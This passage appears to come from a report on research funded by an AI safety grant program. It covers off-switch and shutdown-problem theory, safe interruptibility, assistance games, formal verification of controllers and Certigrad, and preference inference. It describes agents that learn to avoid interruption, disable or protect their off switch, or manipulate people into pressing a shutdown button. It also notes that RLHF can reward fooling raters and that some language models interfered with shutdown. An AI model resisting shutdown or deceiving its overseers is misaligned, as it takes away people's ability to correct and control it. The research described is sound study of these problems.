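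But people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e. That is more than 2, the value of acting without waiting, only if e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot is wrong if it acts. In this example, the robot should defer only to someone who errs less often than it does. A robot that is 95% sure should defer only to someone who errs less than one time in 20, and a robot that is certain only to someone who never errs.

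The paper uses a more realistic human, who errs more often when less is at stake, and a robot whose belief about the action's value U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done without her. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her choices follow the action's value. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random.

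The paper's funding note lists FLI, so the paper is a grant output, even though Kumar's list of publications omits it. The note also lists Berkeley's new Center for Human-Compatible AI, Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Deep Drive Center and the US National Science Foundation. The CIRL paper lists FLI alongside US defence research programs, so FLI can take only partial credit for either paper. When Open Philanthropy was considering support for the new center, Russell also had about $280,000 from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust.

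### When the robot stops deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. But whether the robot obeys then depends on its own estimates of the action and the person, which may be wrong.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed cases in which errors in the robot's model of the reward remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. To illustrate with the numbers above, suppose the action is good with probability 0.6, but a programming mistake makes the robot put this at 0.99, and the human errs one time in 20. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts. With the correct probability, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.5. People want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers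 got something wrong, but here the designers' mistake leads the robot to act without waiting for the human's decision.

A robot with a correct prior can also stop deferring once it has learned enough, because it gains less from waiting as its uncertainty falls. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the reward only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

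Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than the evidence warranted was less useful to its user, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers recommend representing the uncertainty accurately. They add that a robot that knew a person's values perfectly might still lack some fact that she has, which would give it a reason to listen. A person at the switch also can't easily tell a robot that really does know better from one with a wrong prior, which is a problem for the argument that a robot that knows better ought to act, like the car with the toddler.

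The robot also needs a model of how people err before it can learn anything from a pressed switch. Building one is hard, and Owain Evans's 2015 project worked on this problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the game to humans who may be irrational in other ways. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human sends the robot a message about her preferences, and the robot estimates them with a machine-learning model. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, but even an uncertain robot may still disable the switch.

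The main results also require that asking the human does not lower the payoff. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing this in 2022. In the example with a perfect human, a robot should stop asking once a question lowers the payoff by more than 4.

### The shutdown problem

MIRI's approach to the off switch doesn't depend on the machine trying to serve people. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked what utility function would make an agent accept being switched off while pursuing an ordinary goal. They presented the paper in January 2015, before FLI chose the grants, so it is the starting point of MIRI's project, not an output.

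*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists their requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses a button, and it must not prevent or cause the press. Any agents it creates must behave the same way. Otherwise, the agent must pursue its normal goal.

If continuing to work is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 0, the agent will give up anything worth less than 10 to keep people from pressing the shutdown button. If the designers raise the value of shutting down to 12, the agent will press the button itself or frighten someone into pressing it. One proposed solution, utility indifference, gives the agent extra utility equal to what it loses when someone presses the button. Both outcomes are then worth 10, so the agent has no reason to influence whether anyone presses it.

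According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the agent should also want to preserve the switch, even if it can modify itself. Compensation alone doesn't achieve this, because an agent that neither gains nor loses from the button has no reason to repair it and might cut its wiring for some small convenience.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley say that the best Soares and colleagues could achieve was an agent indifferent to being switched off, whereas their own robot has a positive reason to keep its off switch. But *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that this result requires an agent that is already trying to maximise a human's utility, and nobody knows how to build one reliably. The Berkeley model therefore gives the robot a stronger incentive to keep its switch, but assumes that a large part of alignment is already solved.

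In its 2014 announcement of the paper, MIRI wrote that no proposal had met every requirement, which left the problem "wide-open". The grant didn't change this. The Future of Life Institute's list of the program's results includes one item specifically about corrigibility, a 2015 forum article by Jessica Taylor called "A first look at the hard problem of corrigibility".

### Learning without learning to avoid interruptions

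An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to resist interruption without understanding what an off switch is. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, intending only to protect it. The robot earns nothing when this happens, so trying to fetch a box earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

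"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. The designers specify when an interruption can start and what the agent then does, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best without any further interruptions.

In a small example from the paper, an agent can fail this test. In one location it can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to a second location. There it normally earns 1 again, but people may interrupt and force it to take an action that earns 0. Each reward counts half as much as it would one step earlier. Without interruptions, always choosing the 1 is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while staying is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If people interrupt at least half the time in the second location, always choosing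 the 1 is worth less than 1.75, so an agent that counts interruptions as part of its task will stay in the first location, where nobody interrupts it.

Whether a learning program has this problem depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Q-learning, a standard method, adds the immediate reward to the estimated value of the best action available next. Forced actions don't affect that sum, and Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes, which may be forced. It is not safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so. The modified version replaces the forced action in the estimate with one drawn from the agent's own policy.

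The proofs assume a finite world in which the agent can reach every situation from every other and tries each action infinitely often. The agent therefore can't be certain to obey at first when someone presses the button. Its probability of obeying rises towards 1 slowly enough to leave it time to explore. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct, which Russell's group doubts. They proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that learns in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

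A safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has no reason to disable or protect the button. Orseau and Armstrong left it unclear whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly and include PPO, an algorithm widely used to train language models. They also left open how to make an agent prepare for an interruption it knows is coming, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m.

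FLI lists the paper among the program's results, although its acknowledgements don't mention FLI. Researchers later made safe interruptibility one of the problems in a set of small simulated worlds for testing learning agents.

### Private information and new shutdown results

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues, who work at Russell's center, dropped that assumption and found that even when the human is perfectly rational and the robot shares her goals, the best strategy for the pair may be for the robot to sometimes act without consulting her.

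In their example, an assistant has code that will delete some files. The code works on only one of two versions of an operating system. The human knows which version her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
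| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human learns nothing about the code from its request. She expects −1 and refuses if her computer runs version 1.0, and she expects +2 and agrees if it runs version 2.0, so the average payoff is 1. They do better if the assistant runs version 1.0 code at once and asks only about version 2.0 code. She then knows that any request is about version 2.0 code, and she agrees only if her computer runs version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

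Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer if it has no relevant information that the human lacks, and never needs to defer if the human has no relevant information that it lacks. Between these extremes, giving the human more information or the assistant less can backfire and make the assistant defer less often. Letting them exchange a limited number of messages can have the same effect. The human in the example gains by her own standards, so nothing has gone wrong there. But the result undermines the hope that a machine that shares people's goals will always let them switch it off, and machines now often have information that their users lack.

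Some recent work adds explicit rules to the agent's goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber and colleagues' game so that the assistant also sends messages, which makes it possible to define truthfulness. It penalises any first move that permanently removes future options, and shows that a small set of such utilities guarantees corrigibility in the adapted game. *Corrigibility Transformation* converts any goal into a version that accepts updates. The new goal meets four of the five requirements on the 2015 list, and an extension covers agents that the system creates. Engineers would still need to train a system that pursues the transformed goal.

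*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) connects the Berkeley and MIRI lines of work. It adds a shutdown instruction to each action in an assistance game, which makes the shutdown problem a special case of that game. The robot can block or cause its own shutdown, and one requirement is that blocking should never be its best choice when the human wants it off.

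Researchers still disagree about what to require of such agents. The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants agents to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, and not to try to prevent or cause the press. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against causing it, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to shut it down. It also replaces the button with any kind of shutdown request and applies the requirements only in specified circumstances. The definitions from 2015 and 2016 were still in use a decade later, mainly as starting points for other definitions and proofs.

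### Assistance games at a larger scale

For years, researchers solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), a Berkeley team that includes Russell, solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in *AssistanceZero*. Their game was a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The human has the plan of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each wrong one.

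An assistant trained with PPO did almost nothing. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned not to build. It helped slightly more when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may get more reward by keeping the human from building.

AssistanceZero separates predicting the plan from choosing actions. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and predicts the human's next move. During training, the program uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. The estimates of the plan correspond to the robot's belief in CIRL.

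The team also had to model human behaviour, as critics of the off-switch game had warned. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models. Models that assumed people pursue their goal almost perfectly built far faster than real people and predicted people's moves badly. Models that only imitated people built too slowly. The best models combined imitation with planning.

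With such a simulated human, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that AssistanceZero's assistant removed other misplaced blocks itself after they had broken one or two. These results are good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but because the experiment measured helpfulness, they are not evidence about off switches.

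As far as published work shows, no leading laboratory trains its main models by solving assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the dominant method as training on large amounts of data, then on imitating good answers, and finally reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that human raters prefer. RLHF shares Russell's premise that a machine should learn from people what they want. But it can reward a model for fooling the raters, and it gives the model little incentive to ask what the user meant. As future work, Laidlaw and colleagues sketch an assistance game in which the moves are chat messages and the hidden goal is the user's task. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant completed the task.

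Researchers have also tested whether language models interfere with attempts to shut them down, and some have. The off-switch theorems are of little help in predicting which models will interfere, because a language model has no explicit belief about its user's reward to compare with the theorems' assumptions.

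## Machine-checked proofs and the rival idea of testing by experience

The theorems about off switches and logical inductors have proofs on paper, which people have to check. In three other 2015 projects, researchers used proof assistants to build proofs that a computer checks step by step. *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes a proof assistant as a programming language, a language for stating theorems and a set of tools for building proofs. The user writes a program, states a theorem about what it does and builds the proof by giving commands. After each command, the assistant shows what the user still has to prove. A small separate program can then check the finished proof, so people can trust it without understanding why it is correct.

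Somebody still needs to understand the theorem. As in the traffic-light example, the guarantee covers only the stated property of the stated model, and it also depends on the axioms. Selsam and colleagues give the example of an axiom that x/x = 1 for every x. It looks harmless, but it implies that 0 = 0 × 1 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1. From 0 = 1, a user could prove that any program is correct, and the checker would accept the proof.

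### Cars, brakes and the KeYmaera X prover

André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University studies machines that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, which are modeled as hybrid systems. A car, for example, moves continuously, but its computer decides only at intervals whether to accelerate or brake. Platzer's logic describes such a system as a program α that contains differential equations, and states its safety as P → [α]Q, meaning that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every possible run of α.

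Writing such a statement exposes hidden assumptions. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) uses the example of a ball that starts at height H and bounces. The seemingly obvious claim that the ball never rises above H is false if someone throws it upwards at the start. Platzer's proof assumes that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls it down and, for simplicity, that it loses no speed when it bounces.

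Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, apply the same method to a car approaching a stationary obstacle. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical machines.) Suppose the car is travelling at v = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, and can brake at B = 5 m/s². It needs v²/2B = 400/10 = 40 m to stop. A controller that accelerates whenever it has more than 40 m left can still crash, because it can't change its mind until its next decision. If it accelerates at A for T seconds, the car covers vT + AT²/2 and reaches a speed of v + AT. It may therefore accelerate only if

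distance to obstacle > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

With A = 2 m/s² and one decision per second, the car travels 21 m before the next decision and reaches 22 m/s, a speed at which it needs 48.4 m to stop. It may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 69.4 m away. If the controller decides ten times a second, this threshold falls to 42.8 m.

According to the theorem, a car that starts with enough room to brake and follows this rule never reaches the obstacle. This holds for every speed, every distance and every sequence of decisions. Fulton and Platzer also allow for disturbances that push the car forwards or backwards, up to a fixed limit. If a disturbance can take 1 m/s² off the braking, the car needs 50 m to stop instead of 40 m. The proof has to assume the worst disturbance even if it is rare, because a rare event may still happen on a long drive. But if the designers assumed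 braking of 5 m/s² and a wet road allows only 4 m/s², the car can hit the obstacle even though the theorem is still true.

KeYmaera X is the proof assistant for this logic. No program can settle every statement in the logic automatically, so people build the proofs with partial automation. Researchers have used KeYmaera X to verify controllers for ground robots and railways, and for ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They used an earlier version, KeYmaera, on train and aircraft systems before 2015. The Future of Life Institute lists "major contributions" to KeYmaera X among the grant program's software releases, so its money helped improve an existing tool.

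KeYmaera X's results are reliable because every proof step must preserve truth, but it didn't record the steps in a form that another program could check. In *A Logic of Proofs for Differential Dynamic Logic*, Fulton and Platzer extended the logic with statements of the form e : φ, which mean that e, a certificate, is a proof of φ. For example, if a program sets x to either 0 or 1, the certificate for "x is at least 0" combines the rule for choices, the rule for setting a variable and the facts that 0 ≥ 0 and 1 ≥ 0. Fulton and Platzer proved that whenever e : φ holds in the new logic, φ is a theorem of the old one, and they added a certificate checker to KeYmaera X without changing its core. Certificates let engineers use each other's results without trusting the source or repeating a long search for a proof, but at that stage users still had to write them by hand.

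Other work soon filled this gap. *Formally verified differential dynamic logic* (2017) checked the logic itself in two general-purpose proof assistants, Isabelle/HOL and Coq. According to Rose Bohrer's project page, *KeYmaera X Verification*, researchers extended that work by building a program that exports proofs from KeYmaera X and a verified checker that checks them. According to a companion page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, the team also extended safety proofs to machine code, which it tested on a ground robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi. The exporter did what Fulton and Platzer had planned, but it extended the Isabelle work, and the project page doesn't credit Fulton and Platzer's checker.

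### Keeping a learning agent inside proved limits

A proof about braking leaves the controller many safe choices but doesn't identify the best one. Reinforcement learning can find good choices by trial and error, but some of the errors may be crashes. Fulton and Platzer's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* combines the two in a method called justified speculative control, which uses two tests that KeYmaera X derives from the safety proof. The first checks whether an action is among those proved safe, and the second checks whether the car has just moved as the equations predicted. As long as it has, the agent may choose only actions that pass the first test.

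The researchers proved that if the equations describe the environment accurately, the agent never enters an unsafe state, even while it is learning. The theorem doesn't depend on the learning algorithm. In a simulation, a car using Q-learning had to follow another car without hitting it or losing it. The researchers then tested the trained car from 12,848 starting positions, excluding those where a crash was unavoidable. A second version added a 5% chance of a fault that the model didn't account for, which suddenly moved the cars two units closer together.

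| After 100,000 training steps | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved limits, accurate model | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| No limits, accurate model | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Proved limits, with faults | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| No limits, with faults | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

With an accurate model, the limits prevented every crash, as the theorem guarantees. But the car still lost the car in front from 96% of the starting positions, because continually dropping back satisfies the safety requirement. The learner without limits crashed from 82% of them, so it was a weak learner, and the experiment is weak evidence of how much the limits would help or hinder a good one.

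When the car doesn't move as predicted, the agent is allowed to take any action. Fulton and Platzer reason that the proof no longer justifies the restrictions, but this gives the agent the most freedom when its model of the situation is wrong. In a variant, they rewarded the agent for returning to conditions that the model describes. When the chance of a fault was 50%, this reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

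*Safe AI for CPS* suggests giving the agent several models and allowing only actions that are safe under every model it hasn't yet ruled out. Suppose a car doesn't know whether the road is dry, where it can brake at 5 m/s², or icy, where it can brake at only 2 m/s². At 20 m/s, it would have to keep 100 m clear until its own motion showed that the road wasn't icy. The safety guarantee holds if one of the models is right, or if the designers anticipated how to correct one of them and adapt its proof.

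*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the method among several that optimise a reward while exploring safely. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) cites Platzer's logic and the technique that produces the two tests. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the prover to a car controlled by a neural network. Platzer co-wrote software for verified neural highway control that this last paper cites, so the tool was still in use ten years after the grant, at least in part by its original developer.

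### Certigrad, a learning system with a proof

Alex Aiken's team at Stanford proposed to write programs that update beliefs based on evidence, and to prove that these programs obey the laws of probability. The plan named four standard algorithms, including Gibbs sampling, which estimates probabilities from a long series of random draws. The team argued that AI programs are especially hard to debug because a mistake makes them work less well rather than stop working.

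Selsam, Liang and Dill, also at Stanford, had the same concern. If a neural network learns badly, the cause may be noisy data, a poor design or a bug, and engineers often don't suspect a bug. They built Certigrad, a system for training neural networks. Training changes a network's adjustable numbers to reduce its loss, a measure of its error. To do this it uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of those numbers. Some networks make random choices as they run, so the program has to estimate the gradient from samples. Selsam and colleagues used Lean, then a new proof assistant, to prove that Certigrad's estimates are unbiased, meaning that their average equals the true gradient.

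A small example from the paper shows how proving finds mistakes. The slope of the function log(1 + eˣ) is eˣ/(1 + eˣ), but suppose a programmer writes 1/(1 + eˣ). When the programmer tries to prove the program correct, Lean simplifies the problem until it asks for a proof that

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ) for every x.

This is false except at x = 0, and the right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have used. While working on the proof for Certigrad itself, the team found two mistakes in a short piece of code that stored results for reuse. They also found that the theorem needed extra conditions, for example that every step in the network has a unique name and that certain integrals exist. They wrote another program to prove that particular networks meet these conditions.

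The computer checks the proof once, during development, so the proof doesn't slow Certigrad down when it runs. On two processor cores, Certigrad matched TensorFlow, Google's standard software, at training a variational autoencoder on images of handwritten digits, though each pass through the data took 7% longer.

Selsam and colleagues acknowledge the gaps. The theorem assumes infinitely precise numbers, while real computers round them. For speed, Certigrad also passes its matrix arithmetic to an ordinary library called Eigen, which nobody had verified for the project. More basically, the proof doesn't show that the loss is the right thing to reduce.

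The paper's funding note lists FLI grant 2016-158712 but no lead researcher. The paper is therefore an output of the program. Its method closely matches Aiken's proposal, but Aiken isn't an author, Liang had a separate FLI grant, and Certigrad verifies an algorithm that isn't among the four in the plan.

*TorchLean* (2026) pursues the same aim on a larger scale. It lets engineers define, train and verify neural networks inside Lean 4, in a style like that of PyTorch, the software many researchers use to build them. It addresses the problem that many proofs about networks don't cover the program that actually runs. It accepts results from outside tools only after checking them against Lean's own description of the network. Certigrad had shown nine years earlier that a proof assistant could train a network at a reasonable speed, but the similarity doesn't show that TorchLean's developers used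 Certigrad's code or theorems.

### Agents that have to trust their successors

Ramana Kumar's project at Cambridge, with Benya Fallenstein of MIRI, studied machines that improve themselves. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove the action safe, and is considering whether to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, so it needs a general principle that any action the successor proves safe is safe.

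Two theorems stand in the way. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent system could prove any action safe. Löb's theorem, which makes two FairBots cooperate, means here that the agent can prove "if this action is provably safe, it is safe" only for actions that it can already prove safe. It could therefore trust its successor only about things it could have worked out itself. It could fully trust a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

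MIRI's researchers had worked out partial solutions on paper, and Kumar and Fallenstein wanted to find out how hard these were to program. They used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL). Kumar and other collaborators had already described HOL inside HOL and shown that whatever the inner copy proves is true in every model of it. According to MIRI's account of "Proof-producing reflection for HOL" (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar then showed how to interpret the inner copy so that its terms mean the same as those of the outer system. If the inner copy proves a statement of a certain kind, the outer system can then conclude that the statement is true. This depends on an extra axiom, and Gödel's theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable.

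Fallenstein had worried that theory alone would give the team a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lay, and it did. The main obstacle came from polymorphism, a feature of HOL that lets one definition apply to many types of object. There had been no sign of this problem in the theory worked out on paper.

The project started from this paper, which the pair presented in 2015. MIRI describes the FLI grant as paying for the work that followed. The next goal was to build toy agents inside HOL that reason in this way, and MIRI reported in December 2015 that this was under way. Kumar, Fallenstein and Selsam attended a MIRI workshop on self-reference and formal verification in April 2016. The Future of Life Institute's incomplete selection of publications includes no paper on the toy agents. MIRI's logical inductors approached self-trust differently, using probabilities instead of proofs.

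### Growing a system and testing it

Bas Steunebrink's team at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, thought proof was the wrong way to make self-improving machines safe. The team gave three reasons in its proposal. Proofs rely on idealised assumptions that don't accurately describe the world or people's wishes. Löb's theorem makes systems that rely on proof lose trust in their successors. And finding a useful change that can also be proved beneficial takes either extraordinary foresight or an impossibly long search.

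The team proposed "experience-based AI", a system that makes many small, reversible additions to itself without first proving anything about them. It tests each one against experience, relies more on those that work and drops the rest. Researchers would put the growing system under pressure to see whether it kept to its constraints, much as a flying instructor makes a student practise engine failures before allowing a solo flight. The team promised a widely applicable method for controlling this growth.

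FLI's list includes three 2016 papers by Steunebrink and his collaborators. "Growing Recursive Self-Improvers" is about self-improving systems. Another paper is about what it means for a machine to understand something, and the third is about why AI needs a theory of tasks, which would help researchers design tests. The titles suggest that the team spent much of its effort on the ideas a testing method would need.

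Its criticism of proofs is right about the car with wet brakes, but tests have limits too. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without failing, its failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of passing them all. That estimate also assumes that the tests resemble later use and that the system stays the same, but a self-improving system is meant to change. Reversing a change to its code doesn't undo what the system did while running that code. Fulton and Platzer argue for proofs partly on the grounds that self-driving cars have become too complex for testing alone to establish their safety.

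The two approaches can be combined. Justified speculative control uses a proof to limit the agent's actions and checks the proof's assumptions against experience at every step. Developers of today's language models rely mostly on tests, as Steunebrink's team would have expected, but they do so because nobody can prove much about such large networks. Their training methods also differ greatly from those his team had in mind.

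Seth Herd's project at Colorado was about what can go wrong as a system learns. Herd's team had a neural network model of how people's motives guide their decisions, and planned to run it in a very simple simulated environment to study two kinds of change. In motivational drift, the system's goals move away from those it was given. In representational drift, its concepts change, which can be just as dangerous. For example, a robot that always tries to protect people may gradually change what it counts as a person.

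A proof like Certigrad's would not reveal either kind of drift, because every gradient could be correct while the network's goals changed. Herd's team expected engineers to copy the brain's motivational system because neuroscience had already outlined it. Language models developed differently, but the question of whether training changes a system's goals applies to them too. FLI's selection of publications has no paper by Herd either, though this is only weak evidence about what the project produced.

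### Who describes the world?

Much of the case against proofs used to be the effort they took. Selsam and colleagues wrote that proving Certigrad correct substantially increased their workload, even though it made the work less mentally demanding. AI is now reducing the effort that proofs take. Mathematicians use Lean to check proofs that AI systems have found, including some too long for anyone to read in full. Lean suits this job because a theorem about numbers doesn't depend on a description of the physical world. Readers need to confirm only that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should, and Lean checks the proof itself.

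Some researchers hope to do the same for AI safety. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, such as a proved upper limit on the probability of harm. Their approach requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification in that model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up the Safeguarded AI program to pursue it.

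The main objection, which Steunebrink's team made in 2015, is that nobody can describe the real world well enough. A few equations can describe how a car brakes, but a model for an AI that advises a government would have to include how people react to its advice. Even the car's braking theorem assumes that the obstacle's position is known, while in practice a camera and a neural network have to find the obstacle first. Fulton and Platzer call formally specifying correct perception an open problem, since nobody has precisely defined which images contain a pedestrian.

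Supporters can reply that a guarantee doesn't have to cover everything. A model can allow for ignorance by assuming the worst within stated limits, as the braking theorem does with disturbances, and monitors can detect when conditions fall outside them. This works if there is a safe action to fall back on, such as braking, and if the limits are narrow enough to leave the system useful. A car that has to allow for every possible road surface can at least drive slowly. The equivalent is much less clear for an AI that gives advice or writes software, because people may act on a bad answer long after the system has stopped.

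## Learning what people want from imperfect behaviour

Owain Evans led a project at Oxford, with a grant of $227,212, to give inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) better models of how people err. Ordinary IRL allows only for random mistakes, which average out over many observations, but people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A program that assumes people choose almost perfectly may predict this person's behaviour well and still infer that they want to keep smoking.

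### The diner and the doughnut shop

Evans and colleagues began with a program that simulates a person making plans. It has settings for what the person wants, what the person believes and how much the person discounts the future. A reward that is d steps away counts for only

1/(1 + kd)

of its full value, where k measures impatience. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting, and it makes people change their minds. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23 and $110 in 31 days as $3.44, so from a month away the person would rather wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, the person takes the $100 after all.

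The simulated planner can be Naive or Sophisticated. A Naive planner expects to keep ranking the options as it does now, while a Sophisticated planner foresees that its ranking will change and plans around that.

The team's test world is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical doughnut shops. Suppose the cafe is worth 10 to Alice and doughnuts are worth 4, with k = 1. One doughnut shop is three steps away down a side street. The other is four steps away, on the shortest route to the cafe, and the cafe is two steps past it. At the start the cafe counts as 10/7 = 1.43 and the nearer doughnut shop as 4/4 = 1, so Alice sets off for the cafe. At the door of the second doughnut shop, doughnuts count as the full 4 and the cafe as only 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in for doughnuts.

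Beth has the same tastes but is Sophisticated. She knows that the short route would end in doughnuts, which are worth 4/5 = 0.8 to her from where she stands. The cafe is worth 10/9 = 1.11 by an eight-step route that avoids the shop, so she takes the detour.

An ordinary IRL program infers from Alice eating doughnuts that she prefers them, and has to treat her ignoring the nearer shop as a random error. A program that allows for Naive planning can explain the whole walk, and infers that she prefers the cafe. She set out for the cafe, so it must be worth more than 1.75 times as much to her as doughnuts, but she gave in to the doughnuts, so it must be worth less than 3 times as much.

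The program reaches such conclusions by Bayesian inference. It tries many combinations of settings, calculates how likely the observed walk would be under each one, and gives more probability to those that predict the walk better. The calculation requires a rule for how planners make mistakes, so Evans and colleagues assumed that a planner picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(α × expected utility). At α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the planner more reliably picks the action with the highest expected utility.

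The program often ends up with several explanations. If the noodle shop is closed, for example, Beth may have taken her detour because she wanted noodles and didn't know it was closed.

A second 2015 paper, "Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents", added planners who look only a short way ahead or who estimate outcomes from a few imagined samples. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, the team showed that a program built on the assumption that people plan perfectly can make arbitrarily bad mistakes about such planners, even in everyday situations.

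### Checking the program against human judges

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people first saw earlier trips that suggested the diner liked the cafe. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the diner gave in to temptation or avoided it. In another, people saw no earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. The three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for the program and the people, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above time inconsistency in both cases.

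In the last experiment, 50 people saw three trips in which one diner ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the cafe, and 54% of the people thought so too. A program that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that the diner prefers doughnuts.

That match is weaker than it looks, because the human figure has a margin of error of 7 points, so people may have been evenly split, and because the share of people who choose an answer differs from one program's confidence in it. An even split would still be evidence that people don't simply equate what someone chooses most often with what that person values most.

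The program's agreement with lay judges shows that it interprets a stranger's behaviour roughly as people do. This agreement can't show that either is right, because the diners are invented and can't be asked what they wanted. According to the project summary, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Inferring Human Values*, the project would include a harder test on real-world data, with people's own judgements of their preferences as the standard. Both papers that Kumar lists used invented scenarios instead. Evans and colleagues named more realistic settings and a better standard than human guesses as the priorities for further work.

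The project also produced a free interactive textbook, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues' *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (2016), at agentmodels.org. It teaches IRL from first principles to readers who know some mathematics and programming, who can change and run the example planners in a web browser. The code comes from an open-source library, webppl-agents, that researchers can use separately. Kumar reports that the team hoped the book would draw people into AI safety, as similar material had done before. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at MIT recommends it as further reading in the Center's *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, and a June 2026 copy of the textbook's project page has instructions for running it on a current computer. The book has lasted as teaching material, but this doesn't show that anyone builds systems this way.

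### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Temptation is a well-studied bias, but many cases are less clear. In *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but goes to a party after a last-minute invitation. This could be a lapse, or the person could value living for the moment.

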